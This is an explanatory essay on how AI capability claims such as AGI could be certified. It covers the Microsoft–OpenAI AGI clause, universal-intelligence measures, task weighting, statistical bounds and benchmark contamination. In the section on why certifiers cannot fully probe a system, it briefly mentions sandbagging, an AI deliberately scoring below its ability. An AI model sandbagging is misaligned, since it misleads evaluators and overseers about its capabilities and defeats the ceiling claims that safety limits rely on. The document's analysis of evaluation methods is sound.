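# Certifying broad capability in AI systems that the certifier cannot fully probe

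## What it means to certify broad capability

A certificate of broad capability is a statement that an AI system is or is not competent across a much wider range of tasks than anyone has tested. A score of 80 percent on a hundred programming problems measures performance on those problems, whereas a certificate that the system is a capable programmer also covers problems nobody has written yet. The certifier is the person, institution or other AI system that does the testing and vouches for the result, and the examinee is the system being tested.

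In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote such a certificate into a contract. Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), and some terms of their partnership depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Before the new contract, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and according to VentureBeat the six members of its nonprofit board would make that decision. Under the new terms OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

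A lot of money depended on the panel's verdict. Under the terms in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put the share at about 20 percent. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its Azure cloud service's exclusive hosting of OpenAI's programming interface, would also last until AGI. Only the licence to models and products had a fixed term, through 2032, whatever the panel found.

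The announcement did not explain how the panel would reach its verdict. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In a joint statement of February 27, 2026, posted on Microsoft's site, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but they did not describe the definition or the process.

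Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording follows OpenAI's 2018 charter almost exactly, as the quotations in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) show. But OpenAI's public announcement of the deal described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A system that did most office work better than the people now doing it, without being a world expert in anything, might meet the contract's definition but not the announcement's.

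In 2023 a clause on "Sufficient AGI" added a financial test to the verbal one, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. That maximum was then $92 billion for Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gave about $100 billion for the early investors together. Because the AI did not have to earn the money, the board would have had to judge an earning power that nobody had yet observed, so the test still depended on a claim about capability.

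Reuters contrasted these definitions with the triggers that other industries write into contracts. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what a catastrophe bond covered, and such bonds have since increasingly used triggers like the wind speed at a named location. Buyers of biotech companies tie later payments to whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. The phrase "most economically valuable work" provides no comparably clear test, because it leaves open how to value many jobs and whether anyone can measure performance at them before the system is in use.

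The trigger lasted six months in its new form. On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence, still running through 2032, became non-exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. In February, GeekWire reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told CNBC that the company was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". The companies said they made the April change because they wanted certainty and flexibility. They did not say that a panel could not have done the job, and the change is not evidence either way.

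### The parts of a certificate

Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in early 2026 and the panel had only the 2019 wording to work from. The *claim* would have been that a particular system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The panel would have had to settle what that claim covers before testing anything.

The *task family* is the whole set of tasks that a claim covers, tested or not; here it is economically valuable work. Interpreting "most" also requires a *task distribution*, a set of weights that determine how often, or how heavily, each task counts. If the panel weighted tasks by hours worked, cleaning and care would count heavily. Weighting by wages would shift the balance towards medicine, law and finance, so the same system might pass under one set of weights and fail under the other.

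The panel would have needed a *set of tests* drawn from the family and small enough to run, and a *grader* to mark the answers. The grader may be a human expert, a program that compares an answer with a key, or a judge model (an AI model that grades another model's answers). Some measures of capability don't use tasks. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before the later stages of its training (perplexity is the same measure on another scale). A certifier who relied on it would have to show how the loss relates to performance on any kind of work.

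The next component is the *rule of inference*, the step from tested tasks to untested ones. If the panel drew its tests at random from the task distribution, it could use ordinary sampling statistics as the rule. The success rate on the sample would estimate the success rate on the whole distribution, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. A panel that chose its tests by hand, because they seemed important or difficult, could not use that rule and would have to defend another.

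The last part is the *examinee*, which in any certificate is a model together with a set-up, because the same model can score very differently in different set-ups. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and collected the model's results on tests that researchers had proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The prompting, tools, software and further training that a tester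 uses to bring out what a system can do are called *elicitation*.

The AGI Society pointed out another slip. That same month, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had found the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. A certificate for Astra could count the formalisation and verification, but not the discovery of the proof.

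### Kinds of claim

The AGI declaration would have been a floor claim, which is a claim that the examinee can do at least a certain amount. Another example is "this model translates commercial contracts from Portuguese at least as accurately as a newly qualified translator". A ceiling claim is a claim that the examinee can do no more than a certain amount, or lacks some ability, such as "this model cannot break into a fully updated company network". Ceiling claims matter most where the ability would be dangerous. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. A laboratory that agreed to such a limit would have to give the others a ceiling claim about each new model.

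A floor claim is true if the examinee reaches the stated level under some elicitation set-up that its users could adopt, so one successful demonstration is strong evidence for it. A ceiling claim is true only if the examinee stays below the level under every set-up within the claim's scope. Astra's run at 99.9 percent supports a high floor on ARC-AGI-3 and shows that the 62.7 percent result would have been far too low as a ceiling.

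Claims also differ in how they treat failures. If *s*(*x*) is the probability that the examinee succeeds at task *x*, an average-case claim concerns the mean of *s*(*x*) over the task distribution, for example "the model answers at least 95 percent of our customers' billing questions correctly". A worst-case claim requires success at every task in the family, or allows only a stated number of failures, for example "the model never gives a dose above the legal maximum, whatever the patient's record contains". A system that always fails at 1,000 of a million equally weighted tasks and always succeeds at the rest has an average success rate of 99.9 percent. That is high enough for most purposes, but the claim that the system succeeds at every task is false. A claim about "most economically valuable work" is closer to an average-case claim, since it can be true even if the system is useless at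 whole occupations.

Certifiers also have different levels of access. With black-box access, a certifier can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer using a public chat window. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its internal activity, so an auditor could record which internal signals change when the model gives a false answer. Many arrangements fall between the two. For example, an outside tester may be allowed to train the model further but not to read its weights. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, under protocols that include a secure on-site environment. Whether assessors working on site have white-box access depends on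 what they are allowed to inspect.

In terms borrowed from logic and computer science, a certifier is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property in question, and complete if it passes every system that has it. A sound AGI panel would never have verified a false declaration, and a complete one would never have rejected a true declaration. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a panel that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Under the October 2025 terms, an unsound panel would have hurt Microsoft, because a false pass would have ended its revenue share and exclusive rights too early. An incomplete panel would have hurt OpenAI, which would have kept paying after it had met the condition. Real certifiers make some errors of both kinds, so a useful certificate comes with an estimate of how often they occur.

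### Why the certifier cannot fully probe the examinee

Three separate obstacles stand between a certifier and full knowledge of a system, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

There are too many tasks for a certifier to test them all. If requests for a business letter differ in five respects, such as the recipient and the purpose, and each has 1,000 possibilities, there are 10¹⁵ different requests. A certifier who tested a million of them every second would need almost 32 years to finish, and business letters are a tiny part of economically valuable work. Many other tasks, such as running a project for six months, take so long that even a few dozen trials are expensive. This obstacle would remain even if every answer were trivial to mark and the system did its best every time.

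A certifier cannot grade every answer. Anyone can see who won a chess game, and a program can check a formal proof line by line. A medical theory or a company's ten-year plan has no such check, or none that gives a result in time. Grading also gets harder as the claimed ability increases. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that an AGI would "see connections across disciplines that no human could". A panel of humans might well follow such a connection once the system had explained it, but they would also have to tell real connections from ones that merely sound right, in combinations of fields that none of them had mastered. More testing does not help here, because it only produces more answers that nobody can grade.

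A system may also score below its ability, often because the tester chose a poor prompt, left out a tool, or used software that discarded the model's reasoning between steps, as with Astra's lower score. Sometimes the system may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When the certifier is checking a floor claim, a score that is too low leads it to reject a system that deserved to pass, which is a failure of completeness. With a ceiling claim, the same error leads it to pass a system that has the ability the certificate rules out, which is a failure of soundness.

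## Choosing the tasks that "broad" refers to

Before testing a claim of general capability, a certifier must decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. People have chosen very different tasks. In 1970, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical work, leaving only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Under those definitions, a system might count as general even if it could not make coffee.

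Some definitions leave the tasks open. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels for grading AI systems, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". A system counts as "emerging AGI" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Scientific American pointed out that the proposal does not specify which tasks, how many of them a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to measure the human skill level. Two certifiers could therefore follow the proposal and still disagree about the same system.

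### Averaging over every possible environment

A certifier could try to avoid the choice by counting every task there is. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gave this idea a mathematical form. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

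Here π is the agent, the system under test. Each μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

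K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer that whoever defines the score has to choose. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. The sum of all the weighted rewards, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

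The formula matches ordinary ideas about generality in some clear cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would collect a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment is fairly complex, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly all the others. A very simple learning program that remembers which actions were rewarded would score higher, because it could exploit regularities in many environments.

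Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments add up to infinity. They gave simpler environments more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argued that an intelligent agent bets on the simpler pattern, and that a test should reward this bet on average.

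*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. For a certifier, the more practical problem is that a task like running a hospital ward takes a very long description, so it would count for almost nothing in the score, however much people need a system to do it well.

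Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can identify all of them. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate of K(μ), but researchers can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore worked on an approximation, noting that a measure computable only in the limit is not straightforward to turn into a practical test.

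The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter knew that K(μ) depends on the machine, but they relied on a theorem that switching machines changes K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expected to be small for reasonable machines. The theorem gives less protection than it seems to, because an environment's weight depends exponentially on K(μ), so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

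*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of weights can distort the score. It describes an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward at all. The definition allows weights that put 99.9 percent of the total on this environment. Under those weights, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and an agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever either could do elsewhere. The paper also proves that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a choice of weights under which it comes arbitrarily close to the top score. AIXI, the theoretical agent that earns the highest possible score under one set of weights, can score close to zero under another set that lets other agents score close to 1.

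Leike and Hutter regard the machines they built to mislead AIXI as unnatural, and no certifier would pick one by accident. But they had no accepted test for whether a machine is natural. A 2010 attempt to derive such a test from how easily machines can simulate each other failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard computer only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of standard computer. A certifier can still choose a machine and publish the choice, which gives the score a definite meaning, but only relative to that machine.

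In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a practical test. It was meant to work for humans, animals and machines of any ability and speed, and to give an approximate score whenever the tester stopped it, with a better approximation the longer it ran. They replaced the uncomputable complexity with a computable one and gave complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter had. They also restricted the environments to ones that react promptly to the agent's actions, can distinguish between agents, and have balanced expected scores so that the average is meaningful. The test adapts to the examinee, much as some computerised exams give harder questions to candidates who are doing well.

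Their changes make the test usable by reintroducing choices. The tester can pick a different class of environments to measure something narrower, such as skill at predicting sequences. The broad version measures general intelligence only if the machine that generates the environments is unbiased, and Leike and Hutter's results show how hard it is to say what "unbiased" means here. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists follow-up work that includes trials on humans and on Q-learning, a standard program that learns from rewards, so people have at least run tests of this kind.

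### Choosing a smaller task family

Researchers who want a result about today's systems usually start from a much smaller family of tasks. One option is to borrow the tests that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides general human intelligence into broad abilities, and these into narrow ones such as induction or associative memory. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together.

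Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests to cover ten core domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and combined the results into a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. The models did well on tests that called for knowledge but had severe deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories.

This definition gives a certifier a fixed list of tasks, a human standard and decades of experience with the tests. But it also relies on assumptions about people that may not hold for machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that gets a certain score on a human exam won't necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made a similar complaint in 2010, when relatively simple, specialised programs could already do well on psychometric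 tests without the abilities those tests measure in people, and again in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). Covering ten domains partly addresses this, since a program built for one kind of puzzle would fail in the other nine. However, if the ten domains count equally towards a single percentage, a system that cannot store any new memories can still score 90 percent, even though it would be a poor replacement for most employees.

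ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it, uses a different kind of task. It puts a system in unfamiliar environments that require as little existing knowledge as possible, and measures how efficiently the system learns something new. To do well, the system has to work out how each environment behaves and plan its actions accordingly. According to the AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

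That is strong evidence that Astra can learn quickly in environments of this kind. Certifying broad capability would also require an argument that systems good at learning unfamiliar games tend to be good at learning, say, how a new employer handles complaints. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not make that argument. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI", and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

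Developers can tailor their systems to any published family of tests. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a proposal from 2026, tries to prevent this with a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs a task and keeps it secret from both the AI and its human competitor until the test begins. However, the task distribution then depends on what the judges happen to think of. A judge trained as an accountant would test different things from one trained as a nurse, and a pass from one might not mean much to the other.

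The most direct way to test a claim about economically valuable work is to use tasks from that work. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) argues that AI researchers have relied too much on artificial puzzles that match their intuitions about intelligence, and should instead ask for reliable performance of the jobs they want AGI to do. He borrows three kinds of test from data science, where companies check a model before they let it handle loans or insurance.

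Hawkins's first test is for whether a system can do research. To keep the answer out of the training data, he would train the system only on material from before the Bitcoin white paper was published. He would then give it the earlier work that the paper built on and see whether it could produce something equivalent. In another test, he would remove all material on one subject in one language from the training data, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language. For office work, he proposes a simulator in which the system processes documents according to a job manual whose rules occasionally conflict. A good employee would notice the conflict and ask for more information or pass the case to a manager.

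Hawkins also varies how much help the system gets. In the easiest version of the office test, the instructions name the rules that may conflict and list what to do if they do. In the hardest, the instructions are only to process the inbox according to the manual. This variation is useful because a claim that a system "can do administrative work" is much weaker if a person has to point out every difficult case in advance.

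The designs would be expensive to carry out, and Hawkins reports no trials of them. The Bitcoin test requires retraining a large model from scratch on old data, and the certificate would apply to the retrained model. A certifier with a finished model could use research that appeared after the model's training data ended, but would have to find new examples for each new model.

### How much the weights matter

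Every one of these approaches ends with a choice of tasks and weights. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable, and that the sentence "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone fills in the choices. In his definition, AGI is a relation between a system, a task family, a task distribution, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The system must meet nine requirements, which include competence across the task family, the ability to adapt and robustness to small changes in the tasks. (He also argues that no algorithm can decide from a system's code, in every case, whether it meets them.)

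His proof that generality is relative uses a system that does better on one task than on another. The system can pass if all the weight is on the first task and fail if it is all on the second. A related result is that a system's lowest average score over all possible task distributions is its score on its worst task, because a distribution can put all its weight there. A claim of high average performance under every distribution is therefore a claim about worst-case performance.

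Even when a certifier tests several tasks, the weight given to each can decide whether a system passes. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported scores for Astra as 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. If mathematics gets 90 percent of the weight and computer use gets 10 percent, the average is 95.1 percent. With the weights reversed, it is 75.1 percent. A certifier who required 95 percent would pass Astra under the first set of weights and fail it under the second.

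Majumdar goes further and claims that arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution can destroy a system's generality. His competence requirement is that the system succeed on at least a stated share of the tasks, by weight. Suppose that share is 95 percent and a system succeeds on 95.5 percent. If we move 1 percent of the weight, taken evenly from all tasks, to tasks that the system fails, its success rate drops to 0.99 × 95.5, or about 94.5 percent. The system no longer qualifies, even though it hasn't changed.

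The example works because the system was close to the pass mark. If it had succeeded on 99.9 percent of the tasks, the same shift would have left it at 98.9 percent, and a shift of about 4.9 percent would have been needed to bring it below 95. Majumdar's proof covers only shifts larger than the failure rate that the requirement tolerates, here 5 percent. It does not support the words "arbitrarily small", which are true only of a system exactly at the pass mark or a requirement that tolerates almost no failures.

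A small shift in the weights given to tasks can change the average score only slightly. If each task is scored from 0 to 1, moving 1 percent of the weight changes the average by at most 0.01, which happens when the weight moves between tasks scored 1 and tasks scored 0. Even so small a change can reverse the verdict if the average is close to the pass mark.

Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap. It covers changes to the tasks, such as rewording a question. Under it, a system fails the robustness requirement if a permitted change makes it do noticeably worse on any share of the tasks, however small. This follows only if the requirement allows no failures. If the requirement lets the system do worse on up to 5 percent of tasks, a system that does worse on 1 percent after a rewording still meets it.

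If users' tasks differ from the tested distribution by at most 2 percent of the weight, a system that really succeeds on 97 percent of the tested distribution will succeed on at least 95 percent of theirs. A certifier can tell buyers the score, the weights and the size of the shift the certificate allows for. But the size of the actual shift is hard to know. A hospital that buys a system certified on general office work might move more than half of the weight to tasks that had little weight in the test, which is more than any sensible margin would cover.

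### The AGI claims of September 2026

According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Jensen Huang's announcement of September 6, 2026, consisted of the three words "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman had been more guarded at the briefing before Astra's launch, where, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Neither man had given a definition or a threshold, so neither statement could be tested.

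People who disagreed had to supply their own definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He was responding to the idea that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. One clear failure would refute that idea, but not the claim that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI.

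The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester in turn criticised Marcus, who had helped to develop the psychometric definition of AGI but in this argument used a list of ten tasks from a bet. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Whichever standard is better, such disputes are hard to settle after a system is released, because everyone can already guess which tests it would pass. A certifier who publishes the tasks and the pass mark beforehand at least avoids the suspicion of having chosen them to get a particular result.

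Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society published its comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The Society stated that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and the proposals it listed have little in common. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a system to do whole human jobs. The list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test, and the ten tasks that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight. The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Astra had not yet been tested directly on some of the other abilities that researchers had proposed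 as parts of general intelligence.

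## Inferring from tested tasks to untested ones

If a certifier draws tests at random from the task distribution, the share of tests the examinee fails estimates its failure rate on the whole distribution. The calculation is simplest when there are no failures.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose an examinee fails on a share *p* of the task distribution. One random test then comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. To put a number on this, the certifier can look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

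(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a certifier can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

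The 95 percent figure describes the procedure rather than the particular system. A certifier who always follows the rule has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a system whose failure rate exceeds the bound. If laboratories submitted 1,000 systems, all with failure rates just above the bound, about 50 would pass, and all 50 certificates would be false.

The number of possible tasks is no obstacle to average-case claims, because the calculation doesn't depend on it. With 30,000 random requests for business letters, a certifier can bound the failure rate over all 10¹⁵ possible requests as tightly as if there were only a million. The calculation also doesn't depend on how the examinee works.

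If some tests fail, certifiers usually use the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every failure rate that would not make the observed number of failures too surprising. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that reads inputs of about 43,700 events each. An input counts as a pass only if the model reads every event correctly. With 299 passes out of 299, the certifier can state a pass rate of at least 99 percent. One failure among the 299 would lower that to 98.4 percent, and stating 99 percent with one failure allowed takes 473 inputs. The certifier has to fix the number of inputs before testing, because someone who can stop at any time may stop during a lucky streak.

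The 299 inputs contain about 13 million events, but the certificate counts each input as one trial because errors within an input may have a common cause. If a model loses its place once and gets everything after that wrong, the events in that input are far from independent tests. The same problem arises in ordinary benchmarks with ten questions about one document.

A test run with no failures never shows that the failure rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the probability of harmful outputs, and notes that the lower bound is zero when no harmful output is observed. The upper bound is still above zero, so the certifier can't tell a system that never produces harmful output from one that does so very rarely.

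### A certificate for language models

To use any of this, a certifier must be able to draw tasks at random. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) draws them from knowledge graphs, which are databases that link facts to each other. The medical graph has more than 100,000 entries, such as drugs and diseases, and about 4 million links between them. A program picks a drug at random, then a disease that the drug treats and another for which it is dangerous. It writes a passage containing the relevant facts, adds distracting text and synonyms, and asks which drug treats the first disease but is unsafe with the second. Because the program builds the question from the graph, the correct answer is already known.

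*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a programming language for writing such random task generators. In one application, a program decided at random whether a road barrier stood in front of a car, and a driving simulator drew the scene. A model that can interpret images then answered a question such as "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?" The researchers tested two small models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on 200 scenes for each combination of model, question and weather, and computed 95 percent confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

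| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Rain made both models much worse at the first question and much better at the second. Someone who had seen only the clear-weather results could not have predicted either change. Each interval is valid for the scenes its program can generate, and even for those scenes it depends on the question. The road was always clear in the right-turn scenes, so the correct answer was always "yes", and a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 percent.

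### Software that must almost never fail

The rule of three requires a very large amount of testing when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait would still be 114 years. One failure is too few for a reliable verdict, and keeping the risk of a wrong decision to a few percent takes about three failures, or 342 years.

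Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first was to fix bugs as they appear, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

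The other way was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of one another, two should almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would. A tester could look for a program whose versions do fail independently, but checking that at very low failure rates would take as long as testing one program. The same objection applies to a certifier who wants to multiply the error rates of several AI models trained on similar data.

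Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by assigning probabilities to a program's possible failure rates. Suppose a tester knows almost nothing about the failure rate, treats every rate as equally likely, and then sees the program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 99.9 percent sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, the tester needs to see 999,000 hours without failure. The tester can reach that confidence with less testing only by starting with good reasons to believe that the program is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence could justify enough confidence in such extreme reliability.

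These arguments depend on how much faster a tester can run the system than its users do. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that handled ten inputs a second, and they assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. If the same test speed applied to a system that receives one input a month, the expected wait for a failure would shrink to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that testers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

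Some uses of language models are also favourable cases. A laboratory that can grade short answers automatically might well run 30 million tests, enough to bound a failure rate at 1 in 10 million. For six-month projects, even a bound of 1 percent takes 300 trials without a failure, or 150 years of project time, although a laboratory could run many projects at once.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

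Sampling statistics apply only if the tested tasks resemble the untested ones in everything that affects success and the grader marks the answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard programming benchmark, met neither condition. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the system being tested reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

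One reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen test problems or their answers during training. The projects and their programmers' changes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models and test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a fix together with the programmer's comment, word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone.

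A memorised fix is weak evidence that a model can repair a bug it has never seen. Adding more problems from the same projects doesn't help, because the model may have memorised those too. If a model scores 80 percent on 500 randomly chosen problems, the ordinary margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, but that margin only accounts for chance in which problems were chosen, not for any advantage the model has on leaked problems.

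The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI asked experienced programmers to audit 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features nobody had asked for. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. The 59.4 percent rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that gave o3 trouble. If none of the 82 were solvable without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would have scored at most about 84 percent, and the best models at the time scored 80.9 percent.

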